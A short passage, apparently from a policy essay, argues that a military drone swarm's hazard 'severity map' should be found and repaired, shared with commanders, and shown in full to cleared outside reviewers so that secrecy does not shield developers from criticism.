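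A severity map would help an enemy who obtained it, but the swarm would have the same weaknesses without the map, so it is better to find them, repair what can be repaired, and classify the rest. The armed force can't keep all of this information secret, because commanders have to know the swarm's limits. For example, an enemy who learns of a rule against launching in high wind also learns which days are safest for an attack. Cleared reviewers outside the program should see the full map, including the unrepaired hazards, since otherwise secrecy would also protect the developers from criticism.
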